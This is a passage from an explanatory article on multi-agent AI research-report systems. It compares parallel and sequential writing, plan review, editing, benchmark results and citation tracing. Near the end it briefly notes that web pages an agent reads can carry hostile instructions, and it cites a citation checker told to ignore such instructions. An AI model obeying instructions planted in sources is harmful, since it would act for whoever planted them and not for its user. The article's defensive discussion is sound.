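Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the rule wouldn't guarantee that the sections agree. Suppose a revision reduces the faults within sections from 10 to 6 but increases the conflicts between sections from 1 to 3. With λ = 1, the total falls from 11 to 9, so the new draft counts as better even though its sections contradict each other more.

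In one report on the safest and cleanest sources of energy, the reviewer found that an early section and the final chapter both ranked the sources. The planner then told the writer of the early section to keep its detailed emissions data and leave the overall ranking to the final chapter.

### What CogGen's tests measure

Tian and colleagues tested CogGen on 40 topics from Our World in Data, a website of research reports with many charts. GPT-5 compared each CogGen report with the one the site's analysts had written, and CogGen averaged 0.499 on a scale where 0.5 means parity. A system that writes in parallel can therefore still produce reports that a judge model rates highly.

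In the ablation, Tian and colleagues removed the reviewer's revisions and kept the parallel writing. Compared with the full system, the reduced version scored 0.461 for organisation and 0.455 for depth, while its relevance score hardly changed. The reviewer apparently helps mainly with the report as a whole, which is where parallel writers need help. Because both versions wrote in parallel, the test measures how much revision improves parallel drafts but can't show how much harm parallel writing did.

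The closest comparison with sequential writing is WriteHere, an older agent that Tian and colleagues describe as serial. It used the same model and search service as CogGen and averaged 0.450. Most of CogGen's lead came from how well it combined charts with text. The two scored almost the same for organisation, with 0.497 for CogGen and 0.491 for WriteHere. The systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of parallel writing. For instance, CogGen reads and summarises whole web pages, while WriteHere works mainly from search excerpts. The organisation score is based on headings and structure, so a report with contradictory figures could still score well.

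The claim that parallel writing made CogGen faster is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues compare the 3.61 minutes CogGen spent on planning and writing with WriteHere's 14.75 minutes, but WriteHere's figure covers its entire run. CogGen's entire run took 20.50 minutes, almost 17 of them on retrieval. Parallel writing may well have shortened the planning and writing stage, but testing this would require running CogGen with its sections written in sequence.

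### SearchArt: isolated chapters, then integration

*SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) isolates its writers more strictly. As in WebWeaver, a planner first collects all the evidence and builds an outline that links each part to its sources. Each chapter's writer then receives the original request, its chapter's outline, and the evidence linked to it. Unlike CogGen's sub-agents, the writer doesn't see the outline of the other chapters.

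When the chapters are finished, an agent reads them all, improves the connections between them, and makes the style uniform. Ordinary code produces the list of references, so that each citation number matches one source.

SearchArt isolates its writers, as LangChain's graph version does, but not its research. Its planner works on the whole topic before writing begins, so it could find that two sources define a market differently and note the difference in the outline. However, the planner keeps mainly summaries in its context, so it could miss a definition that appears only in the full text.

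If the planner misses the conflict, the integrating agent has only the chapter drafts to go by, so it would probably miss the cargo-bike error too.

The published results don't show how well integration works. SearchArt scored 52.55 on DeepResearch Bench with a model that the team had trained for research, compared with 44.70 for the same model before training, so the difference measures the effect of the training. The team also says that writing chapters in parallel makes a long report much faster to produce, but gives no times.

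### The missing comparison

Neither CogGen nor SearchArt comes with a test of the parallel step itself. *O-Researcher* (2026), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, tests such a step only as part of a larger workflow. A planner splits the request into separate questions, agents research them in parallel and write a short report on each, and another model combines these into the final answer. GPT-5 scored 49.60 on DeepResearch Bench with this workflow and 42.92 without it.

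The workflow changes how the system divides the question, how much it searches and how it writes, so the gain could come entirely from better research. A single model also still writes the final report. The size of the gain is uncertain too, because *O-Researcher* reports a score of 46.77 for GPT-5 alone in its main results, which would make the gain 2.83 points rather than 6.68.

WebWeaver and SearchArt already have most of what is needed for a proper comparison of sequential and parallel writing. Both prepare an outline with evidence attached to each part, and their writing differs mainly in whether a writer can see the earlier sections. Researchers could give the same outline, evidence and model to a sequential writer and to parallel writers, then allow both versions the same amount of editing. They would also have to count contradictions and repeated passages, because a benchmark score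 alone might not reflect the difference. A report with two conflicting traffic figures can still be comprehensive and easy to read.

### Shared records and sections that wait

Agents that write different parts of a report can also coordinate through a record that all of them read and update. In *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a system that assesses the security risks of small companies. They credit such a record with making the parts of the system's reports agree.

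At first, a single model wrote the whole assessment. The sections looked reasonable separately but contradicted each other. In one case, the model rated a threat as highly likely two pages after describing the related weakness as adequately dealt with. Its recommendations also ignored budget limits it had noted at the beginning.

They then divided the work among six agents, each of which passed its results only to the next. The agent that wrote the recommendations no longer had the company's profile from the first stage, so it suggested measures the company couldn't carry out. Giving every agent access to one shared record solved this. Gupta and colleagues report that this change improved the output more than anything else they tried.

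They admit that this is only what they observed while building the system, and they never ran a controlled test of the three designs on the same inputs. The finished system's severity ratings matched those of three security professionals in 18 of 21 cases, but this comparison didn't measure whether the sections of a report were consistent with each other.

The system is also mostly sequential, so its success provides little evidence about parallel writers. Only two agents run at the same time, one analysing threats and the other assessing the company's existing protections. Reconciling their results was the hardest part of the project. The agent that combines them needed more rounds of instruction changes than all the other agents together. Agents can read earlier conclusions in a shared record, but they can't see what an agent working at the same time is about to conclude.

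A growing record can also exceed the model's context window. On a graphics card where the model had a context window of 4,096 tokens, all 30 attempts to run the six agents failed, usually because the record was too long by the third or fourth agent. Much larger windows are now common, but a long report with many sources could still produce a record too large for each agent to read in full.

FS-Researcher provides more controlled evidence for keeping an organised record. When Zhu and colleagues replaced its structured notes with a flat file and removed the to-do lists, checklists and logs, the score fell from 52.76 to 48.69. This drop is almost as large as the one from one-shot writing. The change affected research as well as writing, so the result doesn't show how much the record helped the sections agree.

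Sections can also wait for the results they need. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Salesforce that does this for research steps when it writes reports to prepare salespeople for meetings. Its planner marks which steps depend on others. One agent can study a customer's problems with data while another lists the relevant features of a product. The step that matches features to problems starts only when both have finished, and it receives their results but not unrelated material.

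In tests on ten customers, the system scored 3.99 for coverage using GPT-4.1 and public web searches, compared with 3.18 for LangChain's Open Deep Research with the same model. Readability was almost identical, at 3.69 and 3.70. These scores don't isolate the effect of waiting, because Choubey and colleagues also made each agent keep searching until it met preset conditions.

The same rule could apply to writing, so that the revenue section is written only once the traffic estimate is ready. But the planner has to identify such dependences beforehand, and it would have had little reason to schedule the section on cargo-bike manufacturers after the one on market size.

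## LongCat-DeepResearch: sections researched and written in parallel, then edited together

CogGen and SearchArt did not test parallel writing on its own. Meituan's LongCat team came closer with its September 2026 research agent, LongCat-DeepResearch, by giving the same finished plan to parallel sub-agents and to a single agent that researched and wrote the whole report. The parallel version scored 3 points higher on one benchmark and less than 1 point higher on another. Simplifying the planning lowered both scores by more than the parallel version raised them. No person approves the plan, so any benefit from checking it comes from models reviewing other models' work.

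### From the request to the edited report

Three language-model planners each explore sources and write a plan. A judge model merges the plans, a critic lists what the merged plan lacks, and a reviser fills the gaps. The result is a specification called a ResearchSpec.

For each subsection, the specification lists what to cover, the questions to answer, the people, studies or cases to include, and where to start looking. It also has rules for the whole report, such as a cutoff date for sources. In the road-charging report, the entry on revenue might contain a question about how many drivers stopped coming after other cities introduced a charge, the names of two cities that the text must discuss, and links to their transport authorities.

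Each sub-agent receives the whole specification and one part of the report to research and write in its own context window. If the specification includes the council's decision to rule out cameras, every sub-agent can take that into account, whereas LangChain's early section writers saw only their own entry in the outline. The sub-agents still can't see one another's findings or drafts.

When the drafts are ready, a global editor reads them all and decides which section should keep any material that appears in more than one. Local editors then revise individual sections according to its instructions, so no model has to rewrite the whole report to correct one part.

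The plan can change only until section research begins. After that, a sub-agent can look further into its own assignment, but it can't add a section or change another sub-agent's questions. If the traffic sub-agent finds that most cities exempt residents from the charge, it can mention this in its own section, but the revenue sub-agent will continue without that information. LangChain's redesigned orchestrator could order more research at that point.

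A person could in principle approve the specification, since the system saves it as a text file. The city official would learn much more from it than from a list of headings, because it includes the questions and some of the sources. But it would take much longer to read, and participants in the Plan-Then-Execute study overlooked faults in far shorter plans.

A setting limits how many sub-agents work at once. In the team's ResearchRubrics runs the limit was three, so 19 equally long assignments would take seven rounds.

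### A worked example: 19 subsections on managing investments

One task in DeepResearch Bench II is to review the use of AI in portfolio management, the practice of deciding how much of each investment to hold. The review must cover four themes: classical theories, applications of AI, methods for weighing several criteria, and ways of optimising and rebalancing a portfolio. The merged plan had 10, 5, 2 and 2 subsections on these themes, respectively. These 19 subsections form 171 pairs. In 57 of those pairs (45 + 10 + 1 + 1), both subsections are on the same theme, so they are the most likely to overlap.

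The critic found that the plan covered methods for forecasting returns but left out "Deep Portfolio Theory", a 2017 paper by Heaton, Polson and Witte. Forecasting methods first predict returns and then choose a portfolio, whereas this paper proposes learning the portfolio directly from data. The reviser added a question about it to the existing subsection on forecasting, and the finished report has a passage on it.

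Two sub-agents later used the same finding for different purposes. In 1992, Fama and French found that beta, a measure of how strongly an investment moves with the whole market, did not by itself explain why some American shares had higher average returns than others. One sub-agent was writing about the Capital Asset Pricing Model (CAPM), in which an investment's expected return depends on its beta, and presented the finding as evidence against the model. Another was writing about the three-factor model and used the finding to explain why economists wanted an alternative to the CAPM. Both had good reason to include it, so clearer boundaries in the plan might not have prevented the repetition.

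The global editor assigned the detailed account to the subsection on the three-factor model. It told the local editor of the other subsection to keep a brief mention and add a cross-reference. The local editor did this but copied the plan's internal label, so the finished report sends readers to "S1.5", a label that doesn't appear in the heading of the three-factor subsection. The revised sentence also omits the years of the data, 1963 to 1990, which the draft gave.

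The report scored 89.29%. It did not follow the required chronological order and omitted some required content, including Treynor's early work on asset pricing. The critic had not flagged Treynor's absence from the plan, although it did flag the missing paper on Deep Portfolio Theory.

Plan review helped much less with a report on generative AI and the labour market. The user wanted a review of literature from before June 2023, followed by a table of individual studies. The critic found that the plan omitted an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and the reviser added it. The sub-agent located the study and correctly reported that programmers with Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster. But the whole report, which was 121,366 characters long (about 20,000 words), scored only 11.43% overall and zero for information recall.

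The report focused on how many jobs AI might affect and on well-known productivity studies. The benchmark required other studies, such as a comparison of doctors' and a chatbot's answers to patients' questions. The critic had added a study to a plan that covered the wrong area. The requester might have noticed this and asked for research on medicine or scientific writing. They might also have found the plan sensible, since the benchmark's criteria come from one expert-written article, and another expert could have chosen different studies.

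### Which parts of the system mattered most

The team removed or simplified one part of the system at a time and scored the resulting reports. Changes from the complete system are in brackets:

| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 48.68 | 79.14 | |
| Simplified planning | 44.65 (−4.03) | 74.46 (−4.68) | −4.35 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.64 (−3.04) | 78.49 (−0.65) | −1.84 |
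| No editor | 48.60 (−0.08) | 78.00 (−1.14) | −0.61 |

Simplifying the planning caused the largest loss on both benchmarks, on average more than twice the loss from using a single researcher. The simplified version had one planner followed by a reviser. It lacked the judge, the critic and two of the planners, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The single researcher had the complete specification and the sections' combined tool allowance, up to a ceiling for the whole task. This makes the comparison fairer than if the team of agents had more searches. But the single researcher had to do all the research and writing in one continuous history. A stronger comparison would use an agent that starts each section with a fresh context window and can read the earlier sections, as FS-Researcher's writer does. The result therefore supports giving each section its own context, but not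 necessarily working on the sections at the same time.

The single researcher lost 3 points on DeepResearch Bench II but hardly any on ResearchRubrics. This may be because DeepResearch Bench II requires many specific facts, and an agent that researches only one subsection can find and keep more of them.

Removing the editor made little difference to the scores, but this doesn't prove that editing is useless, because most of the criteria reward content. A report can contain all the required facts and still repeat several of them. The team had not completed separate tests of readability or factual support for these versions.

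All the losses were measured on development subsets, which are groups of tasks that the team had already inspected and, in some cases, chosen partly by earlier scores. Each report was graded once, though the team warns that a judge model may give the same text different verdicts. The team also did not test the differences for statistical significance. A difference of 0.08 or 0.65 therefore means very little. The losses from simplified planning are more convincing because they were large on both benchmarks.

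The complete workflow had a much larger effect than any one of its parts. On the full benchmarks, the team compared it with a single agent that alternated between reasoning and searching and then wrote the report directly:

| Model and method | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0, single agent | 47.65 | 33.13 | 60.33 | 47.04 |
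| LongCat-2.0, complete workflow | 53.58 | 48.68 | 71.90 | 58.05 |
| Newer LongCat model, complete workflow | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 | 62.14 |

The workflow raised the average by 11.01 points with the same model, and the newer model added 4.09. Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that LongCat-2.0 can take inputs of up to a million tokens, so a shortage of space may not have been the single agent's main problem. The comparison still doesn't hold effort equal, because the two methods may have used very different numbers of model calls, searches and tokens within the team's limits.

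TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) reports that Meituan has since released another model, LongCat-2.5. The team identifies the newer model in its tests only as "current", so these results may not apply to LongCat-2.5.

### Combining plans helped more than reviewing them

A separate experiment on ResearchRubrics tasks tested four versions of the plan: a single planner's plan, one merged from three planners, and the merged plan after one and after two rounds of criticism and revision. The same kind of sub-agents and editor turned each version into a report.

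GPT-5.5 also scored each plan before any report existed. Plan coverage is the percentage of the rubric's positive criteria that a plan fully covers. Even an excellent plan may score well below 100%, because the total includes criteria about things a plan can't show, such as the style of the finished text.

| Plan | Plan coverage | Explicit requirements | Implicit requirements | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
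| One planner | 53.76% | 84.34 | 82.21 | 81.67 |
| Three plans merged | 60.47% | 89.09 | 87.11 | 85.13 |
| After one review | 63.14% | 91.59 | 82.76 | 84.34 |
| After two reviews | 62.48% | 90.91 | 87.99 | 84.89 |

The unreviewed merged plan gave the best average report score. Merging the three plans raised coverage by 6.71 points and the report score by 3.46. The first review raised coverage by another 2.67 points, but the report score fell by 0.79. The second review recovered 0.55 of that loss.

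The first review raised the reports' scores for explicit requirements, the points the user asks for, but lowered their scores for implicit requirements, the points a well-informed reader would expect without asking. For example, Sharma and colleagues say that an explanation of a medical treatment should also mention side effects or costs. Perhaps the critic concentrated on the wording of the request, and the added questions left the sub-agents less time for other matters. But the score for implicit requirements rose again after the second review, so the fall may have been chance.

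These results suggest that simplified planning did badly in the earlier ablation mainly because it had only one plan, rather than because it lacked a critic. But the two experiments used different sets of tasks, so this inference is indirect.

Three planners can help because one may find a topic that another misses. The gain was nevertheless smaller than it would be if they made independent mistakes. One planner failed to cover about 46% of the criteria. If each planner missed criteria independently, all three would miss the same criterion only

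0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.10,

or 10% of the time, and a merged plan could cover about 90%. The actual figure was 60.47%. Part of the gap comes from criteria that no plan could cover, and the judge may have dropped some good ideas. But three planners running on the same model also probably tend to overlook the same things.

Repeated review can work well when the plan contains everything needed to check it. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), a model planned moves in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks. In one setting, its accuracy rose from 55.7% to 79.5% after ten rounds of criticising and correcting its own plans. A critic can find an illegal move by comparing the plan with the puzzle's rules, but to find a study missing from a research plan, it has to know that the study exists or search for it.

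Models also disagree with experts about quality. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the expert majority on 75.3% of overall preferences, more than the other models. A majority vote of three models agreed on 69.2%, so adding judges did not help. The models were also stricter than the experts about whether a response met a criterion. If LongCat's critic is similarly strict, some of the gaps it reports may not need filling.

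### When more editing helped

The team also tested how much the edited report improves when models edit it repeatedly. An enhanced version of the editor received instructions to check facts, along with up to 24,000 characters of excerpts from sources that the sub-agents had already found, with at most 2,400 characters from any one source.

GPT-5.5 compared the readability of each edited report with that of its unedited draft. It gave a margin m between −2 and 2, which the team converted to a score:

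readability preference = 50 + 25m.

A score of 50 means that the judge considered the two versions equally readable.

| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Readability preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55.87 | 85.91 | |
| Original editor, one round | 56.04 | 85.66 | 50.00 |
| Enhanced editor, one round | 55.15 | 85.18 | 50.42 |
| Enhanced editor, two rounds | 55.68 | 86.87 | 53.33 |
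| Enhanced editor, three rounds | 58.38 | 86.00 | 53.96 |

One round of the original editor made almost no difference, and one round of the enhanced editor slightly lowered both benchmark scores. After three rounds, the report scored 2.51 points higher than the unedited draft on DeepResearch Bench II but only 0.09 higher on ResearchRubrics, where the third round had lowered the score by 0.87.

Readability results also differed between the two benchmarks, which the average score does not show. After three rounds, the margin on ResearchRubrics was 0.500, which gives a preference of 62.5. On DeepResearch Bench II it was −0.183, or 45.4, so the judge slightly preferred the unedited drafts. Yet editing had improved the content score more on DeepResearch Bench II than on ResearchRubrics.

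Some edits fixed contradictions that parallel writing can cause. In a report on online learning, a table described a study as covering the "Arab Region" with 3,348 participants, but the detailed discussion placed it in Jordan, with 280 students and 50 teaching staff. The editor corrected the table to match the discussion, and the report's score rose by 1.59 points. This error was easier to find than the one in the cargo-bike example because both parts of the report gave figures for the same named study.

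Other edits made reports worse. In a report on universal basic income, the editor gave the individual pilot projects clearer sections but weakened the attribution of some figures to their sources. The report gained points for structure but lost more for citations, so its score fell by 1.25 points overall. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) notes earlier research finding that models often fail to detect their own mistakes, which makes the benefits of self-correction fragile.

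A higher score may not reflect a change in the text. In a report on hydroforming, a way of shaping metal with pressurised fluid, the judge credited the edited version with facts it had not found in the draft, although most of them were already there.

The team gives 95% intervals for ten comparisons between versions. Only two exclude zero, and both depend on the same score for three rounds on DeepResearch Bench II. The intervals don't account for variation between repeated runs of the system or the judge, or for the number of comparisons. The team also added tasks to the subsets after seeing the first results. Even if three rounds do help, the cause is unclear, because the enhanced editor also had source excerpts and different instructions. The extra rounds also use resources that could go into finding more evidence.

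### High scores and weak readability

The team compared LongCat-DeepResearch with the research features of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5:

| Measure | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, overall | 55.25 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 50.21 |
| Readability | 49.96 | 51.51 | 51.35 | 49.28 |
| DeepResearch Bench II, overall | 51.35 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 46.72 |
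| Analysis | 60.69 | 52.26 | 51.15 | 51.28 |
| Presentation | 83.13 | 86.98 | 81.02 | 84.81 |
| ResearchRubrics, overall | 79.83 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 64.92 |
| Instruction following | 66.27 | 74.47 | 74.22 | 62.39 |
| Communication | 60.00 | 64.24 | 53.33 | 59.64 |

LongCat had the highest overall score on all three public benchmarks. Its clearest strength was analysis, where it led by more than 8 points. It did less well on readability, where its DeepResearch Bench score was about level with the reference reports and below those of ChatGPT and Claude. On Meituan's own benchmark, LongCat scored 52.99 for presentation against ChatGPT's 74.64, which helped ChatGPT come out slightly ahead overall (76.59 against 76.04).

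The team acknowledges that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive because the system prioritizes finding evidence and covering the requirements. Parallel writing may also contribute, since each sub-agent explains its own topic without knowing what the reader has already seen. The team could have tested this by measuring readability in the ablation with one researcher.

Writing the parts separately may also make it harder to follow instructions that apply to the whole report, such as the chronological order missing from the portfolio review. The evidence is mixed. LongCat scored about 8 points below ChatGPT and Claude for instruction following on ResearchRubrics, but it scored highest on DeepResearch Bench's instruction-following measure.

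The comparison covers whole products, each with its own tools and budget, and the number of reports behind each average varied. Claude's overall ResearchRubrics score came from an outside source that the team could not check task by task. LongCat's lead of 0.30 over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench is too small to mean much. Two other systems scored higher on the benchmark's public leaderboard on 14 September 2026, the better one at 55.99.

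The choice of judge could easily matter more than that. *Autorubric* (2026) had two models judge the same reports from three research products. OpenAI's reports met 62.0% of the weighted criteria according to one judge and 77.1% according to the other. Both judges put Gemini ahead of OpenAI, one by 7.2 points and the other by 3.9.

Other tests are more favourable to model judges. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria from DeepResearch Bench. All five accepted the judge's score on 88.6% of the criteria. But they saw the scores before giving their opinions, and it is easier to agree that a score is reasonable than to arrive at it independently.

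*DRBench Pro* compared a model judge's scores with independent expert ratings of 72 reports. The rank correlations averaged between 0.78 and 0.83 on the three dimensions measured, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the LongCat team also used for ResearchRubrics. This makes LongCat's 5.62-point lead over ChatGPT on ResearchRubrics more believable than its lead on DeepResearch Bench, although the judge applies different criteria in ResearchRubrics than in DRBench Pro. The LongCat team used only automatic scores for readability, so whether people would find the edited reports easier to read is still unknown.

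## After approval: what the search record reveals and what revision damages

After the research starts, a person can still watch the agent's searches, ask for changes to the finished report, and check its claims against their sources. In ChatGPT and ResearStudio, they can also interrupt the run. Studies from 2026 suggest these later checks miss a lot.

### Similar searches, different recommendations

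In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task and some background about the user, then let them work alone. They ran each task for two versions of the user that differed in one fact. In one pair, a student from Suzhou wants to backpack around Southeast Asia for two weeks, and the prompts differ only in the last sentence, which is "Also, I am male" or "Also, I am female".

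In an exploratory study of eight tasks, both versions led the agent to the same broad subproblem in 363 of 390 comparisons (93%), so a list of the topics searched would have looked nearly the same for both. But the agent divided its requests among the subproblems differently. In 41 of 57 subproblems, the difference between the two users was larger than the difference between repeated runs for the same user.

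The main study covered 110 pairs, 24 tasks and five families of models. A language model labelled each search request and each report's main recommendations according to which version of the user they fitted. The label counts as 1 for the first version, −1 for the second, and 0 for both or neither. The difference for a pair is

d = (score of the first user's run − score of the second user's run) / 2.

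If each report fits its own user, d = (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1. If one fits its user and the other is neutral, d is 0.5. If both reports get the same label, d is 0. If each fits the other's user, d is −1. For searches, a run's score is the average score of its requests.

The average difference was 0.15 for search requests (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) and 0.83 for final recommendations (0.72 to 0.92). The difference would be 0.15 if, for example, each agent made 20 requests and 3 fitted its own user while 17 were neutral.

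Liu and colleagues warn that the two figures don't share a scale of strength, so they don't show that recommendations were five or six times as personal as searches. A report needs only one main recommendation that fits a user to get that user's label, while a run's search score averages many short queries. The pairs whose requests showed no difference at all are more informative. The evaluator could compare the final recommendations in 28 of these pairs, and in 27 they differed in the expected direction, which someone reading only the requests would have missed.

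Suppose the city official's council mainly wants revenue in one run and cleaner air in another. Both agents might look up the same schemes in other cities, but the first might recommend charging every vehicle and the second might recommend exempting electric cars. Gemini's live list of websites could be the same in both runs.

Search requests can also be a misleading sign of what the agent will recommend. In some runs, the agent searched for an option that suited the other version of the user but then recommended one that suited its own version. Searching this way is often good research, since an agent should look at alternatives before rejecting them.

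Of the 86 runs in the main study that both searched and saved a draft, 84 saved the first draft after the last search. Liu and colleagues also examined 41 drafts that fitted the assigned user and that the agent then reworded, and in 39 cases the final recommendations still fitted that user. The official would therefore learn more about the coming recommendation from a pause at the draft than from the search record, but the agent would have to resume searching if the draft revealed a gap.

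These findings have several weaknesses. The evaluator read each report twice, with the two versions of the user in opposite order, and gave no label when the readings disagreed, so only 62.7% of the comparisons between final reports received a label. If all the others had shown no difference, the average would fall from 0.83 to roughly 0.52. The surviving human check covers only 13 items. Both main reviewers agreed with the evaluator on the four items it had labelled, but they agreed with each other on only 8 of the 13. The paper also gives totals for 312 items, but these are the 13-item proportions scaled up and add no evidence. No agent used sub-agents, even where it could have.

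The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a search record may reveal little about how the user's circumstances will affect the recommendation. The record can still show that the agent neglected a topic or chose poor websites. Web pages that an agent reads after approval can also contain hostile instructions, which the approved plan does not cover. The citation checker in *CompareDR* (2026) is told to ignore any instructions it finds in sources.

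### Asking for one change

A user who dislikes the finished report can ask the agent to revise it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tests this with five research agents, including LangChain's Open Deep Research and OpenAI's product. Each agent wrote reports on questions from three benchmarks and then received one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Content:** a request to add or correct something. The test picked a criterion at random from those the report had not fully met, and a model turned it into a natural comment.
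- **Format:** a request such as adding a short summary, which should leave the content alone.
- **Reflection:** a request to reflect on the report and revise it, with no further guidance.

The main measure of damage is the break rate, which is the share of criteria the first version fully or partly met whose scores fall after the revision. Suppose the road-charging report meets 12 criteria and the official asks for a paragraph on enforcement costs. If the new version adds the requested paragraph but scores lower on 4 of the 12 criteria, the break rate is 4 / 12, or 33%.

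| Agent | Content requests followed | Break rate after content feedback | After format feedback | After reflection | Change in citation support after content feedback, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | −14.5 |
| Perplexity | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% | −19.5 |
| LangChain (mostly GPT-4.1-mini) | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | −6.9 |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% | Not measured |
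| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% | −4.8 |

The last column gives the average change, over the three benchmarks, in the share of cited claims that their sources support.

The agents followed more than 90% of the content requests but damaged an average of 31% of what they had previously covered. Format requests should have damaged none of it, but they damaged 21%. These break rates count only losses, so a report could still have gained more than it lost. But after content feedback, average coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu, even though the feedback had pointed to something missing.

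Citations suffered too. When Perplexity's agent received the request to reflect, it returned a report without any citations 68% of the time.

The study doesn't establish why revision does so much damage. LangChain's agent, which had the highest break rate after content feedback, writes its reports in one call, so it may rewrite the whole text to change one paragraph. LongCat's local editors might avoid some of the damage by revising only the affected sections, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

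Further rounds can undo earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests it had received after the first revision, but by its fourth version it satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far. Agents had higher coverage and lower break rates when one message asked for several changes, so the official should probably collect comments and send them together.

Simulated comments are clearer than many real ones, so these results may be too favourable. On the other hand, most of the models were small or old by late 2026. OpenAI's larger o3 model still had a break rate of 19.1% after content feedback, but it was tested on only ten questions, too few for a precise estimate. The judge model seems reliable on this task, since two of the researchers agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 60.

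### Two remedies that protected content but not citations

The researchers tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu, using 75 questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a list of specific edits and added an instruction to make only those edits. In the second, a separate model with access to Google Search revised the report instead of the original agent. After content feedback, the results were:

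| Agent and method | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, list of edits | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, list of edits | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both remedies preserved much more of the earlier content, the separate reviser most of all. But the reviser made citation support worse for both agents, perhaps because it hadn't done the original research and couldn't match reworded claims to the right sources. The list of edits slightly improved DR Tulu's citations and harmed OpenAI's. Neither remedy helped much with format requests, where break rates stayed between 12% and 17%.

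Checking only for the requested change can therefore miss damage elsewhere in the report. The official would find the new paragraph on enforcement costs but might not notice that the section on poorer households had lost its main figure, or that a citation no longer supported its sentence.

### From a sentence back to its source

Suppose the revised report contains the sentence "Traffic in the centre fell by 28%." To check it, the official needs a citation that leads to the page and passage containing the figure. If the passage gives 2019 as the base year and the report leaves it out, someone repairing the pipeline also needs to know which sub-agent read the page and what it passed to the orchestrator. The sub-agent may have left the year out of its notes, or the orchestrator may have dropped it while writing. If the sub-agent left it out, its other figures need checking too.

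A log of searches and opened pages records what an agent did but not which evidence supports which claim, as Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. Compressed notes help an agent decide what to search for next, but they also may not preserve the connection between a conclusion and a passage. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing the links between claims and evidence as the agent works, including evidence that conflicts with a claim. They also want evaluations to measure how much effort a reader needs to check a claim.

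Other agents can do some of the tracing if the files exist. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes auditing agents that can read a research agent's saved checkpoints and notes but can't change them. These auditing agents answer questions about where a finding came from and must base every answer on an existing file. Such checks remain incomplete for research agents that write reports. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark covers every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage, and the reliability of the source.

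### Where condensing breaks the link

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research agents on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They compared sentences from each agent in the pipeline with the material that agent had received. A sentence counts as an error if that material doesn't support it, if it relies on uncited material, or if it omits citations it should have carried over. The results for NVIDIA's AI-Q show how errors increase when an agent condenses several pages at once:

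| Output in AI-Q | What the agent worked from | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search excerpts | One page, quoted word for word | 3.8% |
| Search summaries | All the pages found for a query | 62.0% |
| Research notes | Search results from several pages | 70.8% |
| Final report | The research notes and the plan | 30.9% |

Summarizing one page at a time can work well. In MS-Agent, another of the three systems, single-page summaries had an error rate of only 0.9%.

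Combining pages in one note can break the link between a claim and its source. For example, a sub-agent might read three evaluations and write "Charges cut traffic by 10–28%", followed by three citations. The orchestrator then keeps only the higher figure and the first citation, but the 28% came from the third page. The official opens the cited page and finds a different number. In MS-Agent, the break was sometimes more obvious, because the final report cited the identifier of an internal note instead of a source.

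Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which the searching agent made up a claim and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on accurately, so comparing the report with the notes would not have revealed the problem.

Hirsch and colleagues traced each faulty sentence in the final report back through the agents to find where the fault began. They attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, and most of these were faulty citations rather than invented content. The researcher agent had a much higher error rate, but many of its sentences never reached the report. The tracing stops at the first faulty agent it reaches, so it can miss an earlier fault behind the same sentence.

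When AI-Q's orchestrator was given excerpts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the score for report quality hardly changed (52.6 and 52.4). A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised the share almost as much, to 69.6%. With 50 questions and standard errors of 3 to 4 points, gains of about 5 points are promising but uncertain.

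The comparison between stages is also imperfect because AI-Q's researcher ran on a much smaller model than its orchestrator. With a better model, the researcher might have made fewer errors condensing the same pages. The judge model's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

Anthropic's sub-agents also condense their findings, but its citation agent goes back to the collected documents. This could restore a lost link to a source, though not a qualification left out of the report.

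### How many claims lack support

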